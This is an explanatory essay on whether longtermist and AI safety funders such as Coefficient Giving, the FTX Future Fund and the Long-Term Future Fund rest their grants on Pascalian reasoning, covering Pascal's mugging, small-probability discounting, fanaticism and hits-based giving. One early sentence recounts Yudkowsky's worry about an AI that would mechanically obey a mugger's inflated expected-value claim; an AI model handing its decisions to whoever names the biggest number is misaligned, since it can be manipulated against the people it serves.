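# Whether longtermist and AI safety funders rely on Pascalian reasoning

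## What Pascalian reasoning is and how a funder could show it

Pascalian reasoning means choosing an option only because it has a tiny chance of producing enormous value. It is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should live as though God exists, since even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Critics now apply the label to a handful of philanthropic funders who fund work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of that work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people involved hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral priority.

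The funders say that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify action without betting on minute probabilities. The critics answer that even if a catastrophe is likely, any one grant has only a minute chance of averting it, so the case for the grant still depends on the size of the stakes. Both sides may be right, because the probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that a grant averts it.

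### Expected value and the mugger

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Hits-Based Giving*, a policy statement by Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first grant's. A risk-neutral funder, one that ranks options by expected value alone, has no reason to prefer either.

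Few people would object to that, but the same arithmetic applies at much lower probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing 500 million deaths also has an expected value of 500 lives, as does a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 500 trillion. About 8 billion people are alive, so a chance of roughly one in 16 million of saving all of them is worth the same as saving 500 people for certain. At any lower probability, the gamble can match those 500 certain lives only if future generations are counted.

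Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, pushed the arithmetic much further. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a standard formal version of Occam's razor makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. The number of threatened lives can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, so anyone who strictly follows expected value would pay. Yudkowsky expected people to dismiss the threat, but he worried about an AI that would simply carry out the calculation.

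Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at about 1 in 1,000 and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal declines again because he finds the bigger promise much less credible and doubts that the man has that much money. Then the mugger claims magical powers. Pascal, who measures value in happy days of life and has no aversion to risk, puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the usual objections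 to infinity in Pascal's original wager do not apply.

Most people would refuse the mugger, though they disagree about why. Bostrom's Pascal first says that a promise becomes less credible as it grows. That is reason enough to refuse the 20,000 livres, but it works in general only if credibility falls at least as fast as promises rise, and Yudkowsky's notation makes promises rise very fast. Some readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the threats cancel out, since the stranger might just as well kill the people *because* he got the money. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even a slight difference is enough to justify paying. One commenter argued that a person who acts on such calculations hands control of his decisions to anyone prepared to name a big enough number. Another option is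 to ignore very small probabilities. Yudkowsky would not pay either, and he raised several of these explanations as possible sources of his reluctance but did not settle on any.

Not all of these reasons apply to grantmaking. The mugger invents his stakes to get the wallet, and nothing but his word supports them. Evidence about pandemics or AI does not come only from people applying for money, so the worries about exploitation and cancelling threats are weaker for grants. A rule that ignores small probabilities, however, would rule out both paying the mugger and making a long-shot grant. The mugger's argument can also be made without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is a man in a pub who wants a pint, and he argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects it.

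There is a danger in the other direction too. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), an essay written to defend a cut-off for small probabilities, complains that people have stretched "Pascal's mugging" to cover any argument with low odds and huge stakes. The word "only" in the definition of Pascalian reasoning guards against this. A long shot that a funder could also justify in some other way does not qualify. (Decision theorists have formal arguments for and against fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some minute chance of a good that is large enough. One can ask whether a funder reasons this way without first deciding whether it should.)

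### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to its announcement of the new name, it began working on AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Tuna and Moskovitz remain the main donors. They have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). According to Berger's (2026) *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. It is not purely longtermist. The same pool of donors funds its work on malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform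 as well as AI and biosecurity.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded the FTX Future Fund through a foundation. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). The whole team resigned as FTX collapsed, on Thursday 10 November 2022 according to Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In their resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its existing grant commitments.

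The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller and lasted longer. It pooled donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and its managers mostly had other jobs in the field. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Lundin (2026), who runs the successor fund, reports these totals in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

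### Four probabilities

When somebody says that "the probability is tiny", at least four different things could be meant, and the dispute tends to run them together.

The probability of catastrophe is the chance that the feared event happens at all. In 2022 Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, gave a 15% probability that, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap machine substitutes for all human workers would. He described the figure as fair betting odds and as his own view, not necessarily that of the team or its funders. Even a tenth of that figure, 1.5%, would not be a minute probability.

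The chance of making the difference is the chance that a particular grant prevents the catastrophe. It equals the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the grant removes. If the probability of catastrophe is 10% and a grant removes one part in 100,000 of it, the chance of making the difference is one in a million. Funders usually count in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and one in a million is 0.01 basis points. Critics have this number in mind, and it can be tiny even if the danger from AI is high, because a grant may remove only a tiny share of the risk.

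The value of a grant also depends on the probability that the future is vast. If the grant prevents a catastrophe, humanity might go on for millions of years, or something else might destroy it a century later, in which case the grant saved only the people alive at the time and a few generations more. Someone who is pessimistic about the other dangers should put a low probability on a vast future. Counterintuitively, this means that preventing one catastrophe is worth less when the other dangers are greater.

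The last probability is the chance that the worldview which gives the future such weight is right. This is mostly a moral question of whether people who do not yet exist count as much as people who do, and whether it is a loss at all if they never exist. Unlike Beckstead's 15%, a funder's estimate of 50% or 5% here is not a forecast, because no future event will settle the question.

For a simple case the four fit together like this:

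Expected lives = *d* × (*P* + *v* × *w* × *N*)

Here *d* is the chance that the grant makes the difference (which already includes the probability of catastrophe), *P* is the number of people alive now or soon whom the catastrophe would kill, *v* is the probability that the future is vast, *w* is the probability that the worldview is right, and *N* is the number of people in a vast future. The formula is crude and leaves out any harm the grant might do, but it shows that *d*, *v* or *w* could be a very small probability.

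### Two tests on an invented grant

Two tests can help show whether a funder's decision depends on a small probability. The threshold test is whether the funder would still make the grant if probabilities below some threshold counted as zero, a rule called small-probability discounting. The present-people test is whether the funder would still make the grant if only people alive now or soon counted.

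In this invented example, a funder is considering a $1 million grant to a group doing AI safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 10%, and the grant removes one part in 100,000 of that risk, so *d*, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, is one in a million. A catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance that the future holds 100 trillion people, and the funder gives a 50% probability to the worldview on which these future people count in full. The funder's bar, the lowest expected return per dollar at which it will make a grant, is 500 lives per $1 million. That figure comes from an example Coefficient Giving used as an illustration, and is not Coefficient Giving's actual bar. The threshold is one in 100,000. There is no agreed figure for it, and even *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* concedes that where to draw the line is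 somewhat arbitrary.

With everything counted, the grant saves about 5 million lives in expectation, over 99% of them in the far future, which looks exactly like the case critics describe. The grant still comfortably passes the present-people test, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving the 8 billion people alive today is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, sixteen times the bar. It fails the threshold test, which treats a one-in-a-million chance as zero.

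A grant can also pass the threshold test and fail the present-people test. Suppose the same $1 million goes to a stocked refuge from which survivors of some remote catastrophe could rebuild and that, very generously, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference between recovery and permanent collapse. The refuge passes the threshold test, even after one multiplies in the 10% and the 50%. But if it did make the difference, it would save only about 100,000 people alive now or soon, which gives 100 expected lives, well below the bar for the present-people test.

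| $1 million grant | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives, people alive now or soon | Expected lives, future included | Threshold test | Present-people test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 5 million | fails | passes |
| The same research, 100 times less effective | 1 in 100 million | 80 | about 50,000 | fails | fails |
| Refuge | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 5 billion | passes | fails |

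Only the less effective research is plainly Pascalian, because nothing supports it except a minute probability and a vast future. The refuge is a longtermist grant but not a Pascalian one. The original research grant is harder to classify. It passes the present-people test, so it does not need longtermism, but it still relies on a one-in-a-million chance, and 8 billion lives is an enormous value too. Passing the test therefore does not fully answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning. With this bar and this threshold, the same is true of every AI safety grant whose chance of making the difference lies between one in 100,000 and one in 16 million.

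The verdicts depend on the assumptions. The original grant fails both tests if the bar is 10,000 lives per $1 million, and passes both if the probability threshold is one in 10 million. A claim that AI safety "doesn't depend on longtermism" is therefore not very informative without a stated bar. It also matters whether the threshold applies to the single grant or to a whole programme, since a thousand such grants might together have something like a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is no longer minute.

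If the funder of the invented grant cuts its probability for the longtermist worldview from 50% to 1%, future people still add 100,000 expected lives to the grant's value, more than twelve times what people alive today add. A funder who simply multiplies each worldview's estimate by its probability would therefore base the budget on longtermism even while thinking it almost certainly wrong. One way to avoid this is worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of backing only the best guess.

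### What the evidence can and cannot show

Both tests depend on what a funder would have done under assumptions it did not hold. Hardly any documents record this directly, so one has to infer it.

Decision theory can show that maximising expected value without limit leads to paying the mugger, but not that any funder follows that rule without limit. A funder's written policy comes closer to showing this. Coefficient Giving commits itself in its policy statement to maximising expected value, but says it suspects that its estimates err more often towards optimism, and that this can be a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. A funder that reasons this way might well refuse to pay the mugger. However, a policy is a general statement for the public and does not show which consideration decided a particular grant.

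In interviews, people give reasons in their own words, sometimes including reasons that no policy page would mention. But interviews usually take place after the decisions they discuss, and a grantmaker may speak only for himself, as Beckstead did when he gave his probabilities.

A funder may not rely on cost-effectiveness estimates, even though they seem to be the best evidence because they supply the numbers the tests need. Coefficient Giving calls formal analysis of single grants "less illuminating" where the goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism. In those cases it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. A funder with no estimate may therefore still be using Pascalian reasoning, since its staff can have enormous stakes in mind without writing them down. Including trillions of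 future lives in an estimate doesn't show Pascalian reasoning either, if the grant would have met the funder's bar without them.

Spending records are the hardest kind of evidence to embellish, but they reflect constraints as well as beliefs. Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that some of the grants he found most exciting carried legal or reputational risk for the fund's parent organisation, and that over time this shaped what he was willing to consider. The same grant can also fit different motives. A committed longtermist and a funder who cares only about people alive today might both fund the AI research in the invented example. A grant for the refuge would be more informative, because on the example's numbers only the longtermist would make it.

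## Whether a tiny chance per grant makes giving Pascalian

The critics' case fits into four lines.

1. Any one grant against existential risk has only a minute chance of making the difference.
2. The funder makes the grant only because the stakes are enormous.
3. To choose an option only because a minute chance comes with enormous stakes is Pascalian reasoning.
4. So the funder's reasoning is Pascalian.

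The argument is valid, and its third line only repeats the definition. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill, two of the best-known defenders of longtermism, more or less grant the claim about minute chances. They concede that any one action against extinction risk is very unlikely to make a significant difference, and that the usual argument for such actions is that the difference might be enormous. A funder could deny that the case for a grant rests entirely on the size of the stakes by showing that the grant passes the present-people test, but whether it passes depends on numbers that vary from grant to grant. The main reply, which is more general, is that a funder chooses a whole programme of grants, and small chances add up.

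### Adding up the chances

Suppose a funder makes 10,000 grants of $100,000 each, and each has a one in ten million chance of averting a catastrophe. (That is the same rate per dollar as the invented AI safety grant above. A later section looks at where such figures come from.) The grants cost $1 billion in total, and their chances sum to

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000

If 10,000 grants each have an independent one-in-10-million chance of averting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 1,000, which few people would call minute. The exact chance is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 0.0009995. This is slightly less than the sum of the individual chances, 0.001, because more than one grant might succeed and the catastrophe only needs to be averted once.

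The same arithmetic does not make the mugger likely to pay anyone. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger would pay up at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If all 8 billion people alive met such a mugger, and the chances were independent, the chance that even one would get paid would still be below one in a million. The chances would not be independent, since they all depend on whether anybody has magical powers.

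Adding up the chances across grants doesn't make success likely, though. In the example, there is a 99.9% chance that the whole billion dollars changes nothing. At the same rate, a 50% chance of success would take about 7 million grants, costing roughly $700 billion.

That matters because the textbook argument for maximising expected value relies on the long run. Over enough independent repetitions of a gamble, the average result almost certainly ends up close to the expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not for long, so anyone who cares how things turn out has little reason to take gambles that would need far more than a lifetime to pay off. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that this may be sensible advice about one's own life, but that the state of the world depends on countless people making separate decisions, and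 among that many decisions even very long shots pay off eventually. He admits this is not decisive. It seems weaker still for AI safety grants, because they all bear on a single outcome, whether humanity is saved, so their results don't average out as those of many bed net grants do.

### Long shots people already take

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) argues that people routinely act on chances this small. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure comfortably below one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, although a pilot who skipped the briefing would very probably land safely. A building has perhaps a one in a million chance of collapsing in a given year, or less, and the risk stays that low because many designers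 and inspectors each reduce it a little. The chance of a "planet killer" asteroid striking in a given century is roughly one in a million to one in ten million, and most people are glad that somebody is watching for one.

Voting is a closer parallel. Early work put the chance of casting the decisive vote at *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 50 million voters, the chance is between one in 50 million and one in 5 million. The expected benefit to the voter may be a few cents, but for a voter who cares about everybody, the total across the population can be thousands of dollars. If chances below one in a million were too small to act on, nobody could justify voting in this way in an election with more than 10 million voters.

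Lewis proposes that a chance of one in a million or better should not raise Pascalian worries. He then suggests that even this is too strict, and that the chance need only reach one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk. One of the $100,000 grants falls short on its own but easily meets the threshold as part of the programme.

These examples show that a small chance of making the difference is not enough to discredit a decision, but they are less good at showing that AI grants are not Pascalian. A seat belt or a pre-flight briefing takes moments and protects people who are alive now, so nobody needs enormous stakes to justify it, whereas a billion dollars has serious competing uses. Engine failure rates also come from millions of flights, while no comparable record exists of averted AI catastrophes. One commenter on Lewis's post argued that this difference in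 evidence is what matters. On this view, even a one in a trillion chance is fine to act on if it rests on a well-tested model, and the Pascalian chances are those that people have more or less made up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis partly agreed but preferred a numerical adjustment, in which someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish cuts the estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then takes the lower estimate at face value.

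### When the sum goes wrong

The figure of one in 1,000 is based on the assumption that the grants succeed or fail independently, which may well be false for grants in one field. Many research projects could rest on the same guess about what dangerous AI systems will look like, and they would all fail if that guess is wrong. In every row of this table, each grant has a one in ten million chance of success, but the whole programme's chance varies by a factor of 10,000 between rows.

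| How the 10,000 grants are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 approaches of 100 grants each; all grants within an approach succeed or fail together | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All rely on one assumption that has a one in a million chance of being true | at most 1 in 1 million |
| All succeed or fail together | 1 in 10 million |

Overlap like this also makes the grants less valuable. If all 10,000 succeed or fail together, funding one gives the programme the same chance of success as funding them all. A careful funder would therefore estimate how much each grant adds to the chance of success from the grants already made. These increments sum to the programme's chance however closely the grants are related, but they may be much smaller than the chance each grant would have had on its own.

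The reply also fails if the programme's own chance of success is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest one in 100,000 as a lower bound on the chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Each $100,000 grant would then have a one in a billion chance, and the programme would be a hundred times less likely to succeed than in the example. One in 100,000 is still ten times Lewis's threshold, but someone with a higher threshold could reasonably dismiss the entire programme.

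Greaves and MacAskill also describe a much less favourable set of assumptions. If the probability of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, the whole programme would have a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With 100 trillion expected future people, it would save 0.001 lives per $100, which is fewer than bed nets save, so a funder who maximised expected value would decline to fund it. But if the expected number of future people were 10,000 times larger, the same programme would save ten lives per $100, and the case for it would be Pascalian however one grouped the grants. Greaves and MacAskill consider credences this low unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

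Often nobody knows what the programme's chance is. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay defending concern about AI, says that people can reason tolerably about chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at around one in a billion. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly argues that evidence usually has too little resolution to fix a determinate probability for a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero.

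If a funder calculates the chance for a single grant by dividing an estimate for the whole field, the one in ten million is only as reliable as the one in 1,000 it came from. Adding the small chances up again just returns the original number. In that case, the adding-up reply shows that "one in ten million" is a misleading way to describe the decision, but it gives no new reason to believe that the programme works.

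### Ignoring small probabilities

A critic might want a simple rule that blocks Pascal's mugging, and small-probability discounting, which treats very small probabilities as zero, looks like one. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and Monton, who defended it in 2019, named it "Nicolausian discounting" after him. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) recount this history in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and consider the usual formulation fatally flawed.

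A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold gives different answers depending on how grants are grouped. With a threshold of one in a million, it rejects each of the 10,000 grants but accepts them as a bundle. It would approve a single $2 million grant and reject twenty grants of $100,000 for the same work. The Long-Term Future Fund would have lost out to bigger funders merely because it made smaller grants. Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road, estimating that failing to look both ways once adds roughly an 8 in a million risk of injury. A strict enough rule would ignore that risk every time, yet nobody wants to ignore it over a lifetime of crossings.

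Grouping is a problem for outcomes as well as for choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. If "ten years of happy life" counts as one outcome, the rule keeps it. If each of the countless ways those years might go counts as a separate outcome, each falls below the threshold and the offer is worth nothing. Their fix, tail discounting, ranks outcomes by value and ignores only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. An outcome falls in the upper tail if the chance of getting something at least that good is below the threshold. The ten happy years then still count, however finely they are described.

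Tail discounting has a surprising consequence for grants. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Neither catastrophe nor survival is then an improbable outcome, so the rule ignores neither of them, and a grant that shifts the balance by one in ten million counts at full weight. The grant disappears only if the threshold applies to the chance of making the difference, which is how the threshold test treated the invented grant above. Applied to outcomes, the rule still disposes of the mugger, whose payout is itself wildly improbable. It also has no grouping problem with grants, because each one counts in proportion to its effect. (If a vast future is itself too improbable to pass the threshold, the rule drops that part of the grant's value and leaves the present people.)

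So the funders' answer to the critics may depend on whether a donor should care about how the world goes or about the difference the donor makes to it. Greaves and MacAskill face the same choice when they discuss aversion to ambiguous probabilities, and they think an altruist should care about the state of the world. Critics can reject this view, and Wilkinson himself allows that it is somewhat plausible for people to care how much good they actually bring about. A rule based only on outcomes also sets no lower limit on the chance of making the difference. It would count a grant with a one in a quintillion chance in full, so it does not answer critics who object to making such grants.

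Nicholas Smith defends a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. He argues that people with limited time cannot be perfectly precise, so they must be free to treat probabilities very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same leniency would apply to the threshold itself. If people may ignore anything below some small number, they may also ignore anything below twice that number, then three times, and so on until they may ignore everything. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that longtermism can survive even if people discount small probabilities.

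### What it costs to refuse every long shot

Beckstead and Thomas show that Pascalian reasoning, which critics usually assume is a mistake, is hard to avoid altogether. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

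The central step is transitivity: if one ticket beats another, it must also beat every ticket that the other one beats. If every swap is an improvement, transitivity makes the last ticket better than the first. That leaves three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

- A **timid** theory rejects at least one swap. At some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
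- A **reckless** theory accepts them all, however tiny the final chance. This is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- A **non-transitive** theory accepts each swap and denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

Timid theories, such as those that cap value or ignore tiny probabilities, have odd consequences. If value has an upper limit, good things that happened long ago in remote galaxies could have brought the universe close to it, which would make lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty almost worthless. If probabilities below some threshold are ignored, a chance just under the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just over it of creating one. Such theories also don't reliably rule out long shots, since with a threshold of 0.00001, a gamble with a probability of 0.000011 still counts.

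Recklessness has its own problems. It implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results, and it leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly everything on research into achieving infinite value, even though it is almost sure this is impossible. They are not inclined towards the non-transitive option, but they do not examine it in depth. They treat the problem as an unresolved paradox.

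Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life with spending it on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has some tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He thinks funding it is less absurd than accepting what follows from refusing all such gambles.

One of his arguments is, roughly, that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept one of two results. Suppose that a one in a million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. The gamble might still be better than saving one life for certain if it could save enough people. But then it would stop being better when the lives on both sides were multiplied by 1,000, even though the two choices have exactly the same structure. Alternatively, the gamble might never beat any certain benefit, no matter how small.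 In that case, if the probability rises from one in a million to certainty in tiny steps, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, beats even the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

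A critic can accept one of these consequences and still object to fanaticism. Wilkinson assumes that total value grows without limit as lives are added, and someone who rejects that may not mind if the ranking changes with scale. But the arguments do mean that calling a grant "Pascalian" isn't enough to refute the case for it. A funder that says it ignores tiny chances should also explain where it draws the line. Still, a funder can act on a chance of one in ten million and refuse one in 10 quadrillion without having a view about every probability in between. No single grant commits a funder to fanaticism, because fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities, however small.

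### Philosophers who helped to run a fund

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They consider a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, and they agree that it seems at least permissible to save the 1,000. They cite an earlier draft of Beckstead and Thomas's paper to suggest that avoiding fanaticism may have implications that are too hard to accept.

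They also argue that the probabilities are not so small when considering what society as a whole can do. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride or a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, though each carries about a one in a million risk of death. Their lower bound of one in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI spending is ten times as high.

They are less sure about individual donors. If $10 billion reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces it by one in 100 billion. (The paper mistakenly prints one in ten billion.) They doubt that any everyday decision relies on a chance of that size. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which might cut the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people have other reasons for doing that. They tentatively conclude that intuitions about society are the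 ones to trust and that fanaticism does not undermine longtermism, but they still list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

Two of these philosophers had a direct role in giving money away. Beckstead led the FTX Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. Beckstead had also worked at Open Philanthropy, which was listed as his affiliation on the 2021 working version of his paper with Thomas. But their publications may not reflect the fund's motives.

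If anything, Beckstead's publications suggest that he leans away from fanaticism. According to Wilkinson, Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis treated even a weak form of fanaticism as enough to discredit a moral theory. His later paper with Thomas grew out of that thesis and endorses no solution. A critic could fairly say that the head of the fund knew exactly where unlimited expected-value reasoning leads, but he could have known about the problem and still avoided it.

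MacAskill's paper is closer to practice, because it concerns real money and puts a number on AI spending. It is decent evidence that he would not have ruled out a grant just because its chance of making the difference was tiny. But he could also have used the paper's reasoning to approve such a grant without deciding whether to accept fanaticism. The Future Fund's upper target for its first year matched the $1 billion in the paper's estimate for AI, so he could have thought of the fund as acting at the level of society. The paper does not show whether he did, and he did not make the fund's decisions alone. A grantmaker who accepted fanaticism and one who rejected it could have approved the same AI grants in 2022, as long as both believed that the grants together had something like a one in 1,000 chance of making the difference.

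## Hits-based giving in policy and in individual grants

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, publicly rejected Pascalian reasoning years before he recommended any AI safety grants. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people were making a statistical mistake when they claimed that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best to support because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Five years later, Open Philanthropy adopted a policy of backing projects that would probably fail. Whether the two positions are compatible depends on how the 2011 argument works.

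### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Karnofsky started from the beer ratings on BeerAdvocate, which in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review scored (1 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/11, or about 3.78, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what it makes sense to believe before looking at the evidence.

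Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of possible errors instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess is an average of the two, with each weighted by its precision, meaning one divided by its variance:

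Adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *X* is the estimate, and *e* is the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose a person's experience of what their actions usually achieve gives a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that a certain action is worth 1,000, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is

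(0/1 + 1,000/1,000,000) ÷ (1/1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.001

The same estimate with an error of only 1 would come out at 500. When the error is as large as the estimate, the formula reduces to *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is just under 1/*X* for large values. The mugger therefore weakens his case by promising more, and a claim of a million is worth about a millionth. Karnofsky compared this with assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, which sounds very cautious. Under that assumption, the claim of 1,000 is still worth 0.1, a hundred times what his formula gives, and the claim of a million is worth 100.

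Even unbiased estimates need an adjustment like this, because a funder that picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's argument as one proposed solution, although Karnofsky did not mention the curse directly.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the prior is a bell curve. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1, the chance that an action is worth 1,000 or more is below one in 10^200,000, so the prior effectively rules out enormous results before anyone makes an estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected that the right distribution for the mugger is neither normal nor log-normal. He did not explain why, to avoid going off topic.

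A log-normal prior, which Karnofsky also allowed, applies the bell curve to orders of magnitude and discounts long shots much less than a normal prior does. Suppose a typical grant is worth 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. An estimate of 1,000 whose error has a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000 then shrinks to about 2, roughly the value of an ordinary grant. If the error's standard deviation is only a factor of ten, the estimate shrinks to about 32, still far better than most grants. Under this prior, a funder has good reason to look for exceptional grants if it can keep its errors small.

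Ord also pointed out that the post seemed to confuse whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Amodei replied that the objection was practical, since expected value might be the right goal in the abstract, but explicit calculations of it are usually misleading, and heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula and declined to give a numerical prior for charities. His argument is good evidence that he would have refused to pay the mugger, and he could do so without setting a threshold below which to ignore probabilities. Its implications for an AI safety grant are less clear, because they depend on a prior and an error that he thought people could rarely quantify.

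### A policy of expecting failure

In 2016, Open Philanthropy set out its policy of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail and expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was open even to work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the expected value was high enough. His main evidence was historical. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation funded crop research that helped start the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. He acknowledged that survivorship bias might distort such examples, though he noted that the philanthropists behind them were already prominent and came from a fairly short list. At a donor event in December 2017, according to a transcript published by GiveWell (2018), he said it would be fine to try ten such things and have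 only one work.

The policy also gave up several safeguards that GiveWell's donors were used to. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement. Karnofsky reasoned that good evidence takes sustained and well-funded work to produce, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. In 2011 he had preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more.

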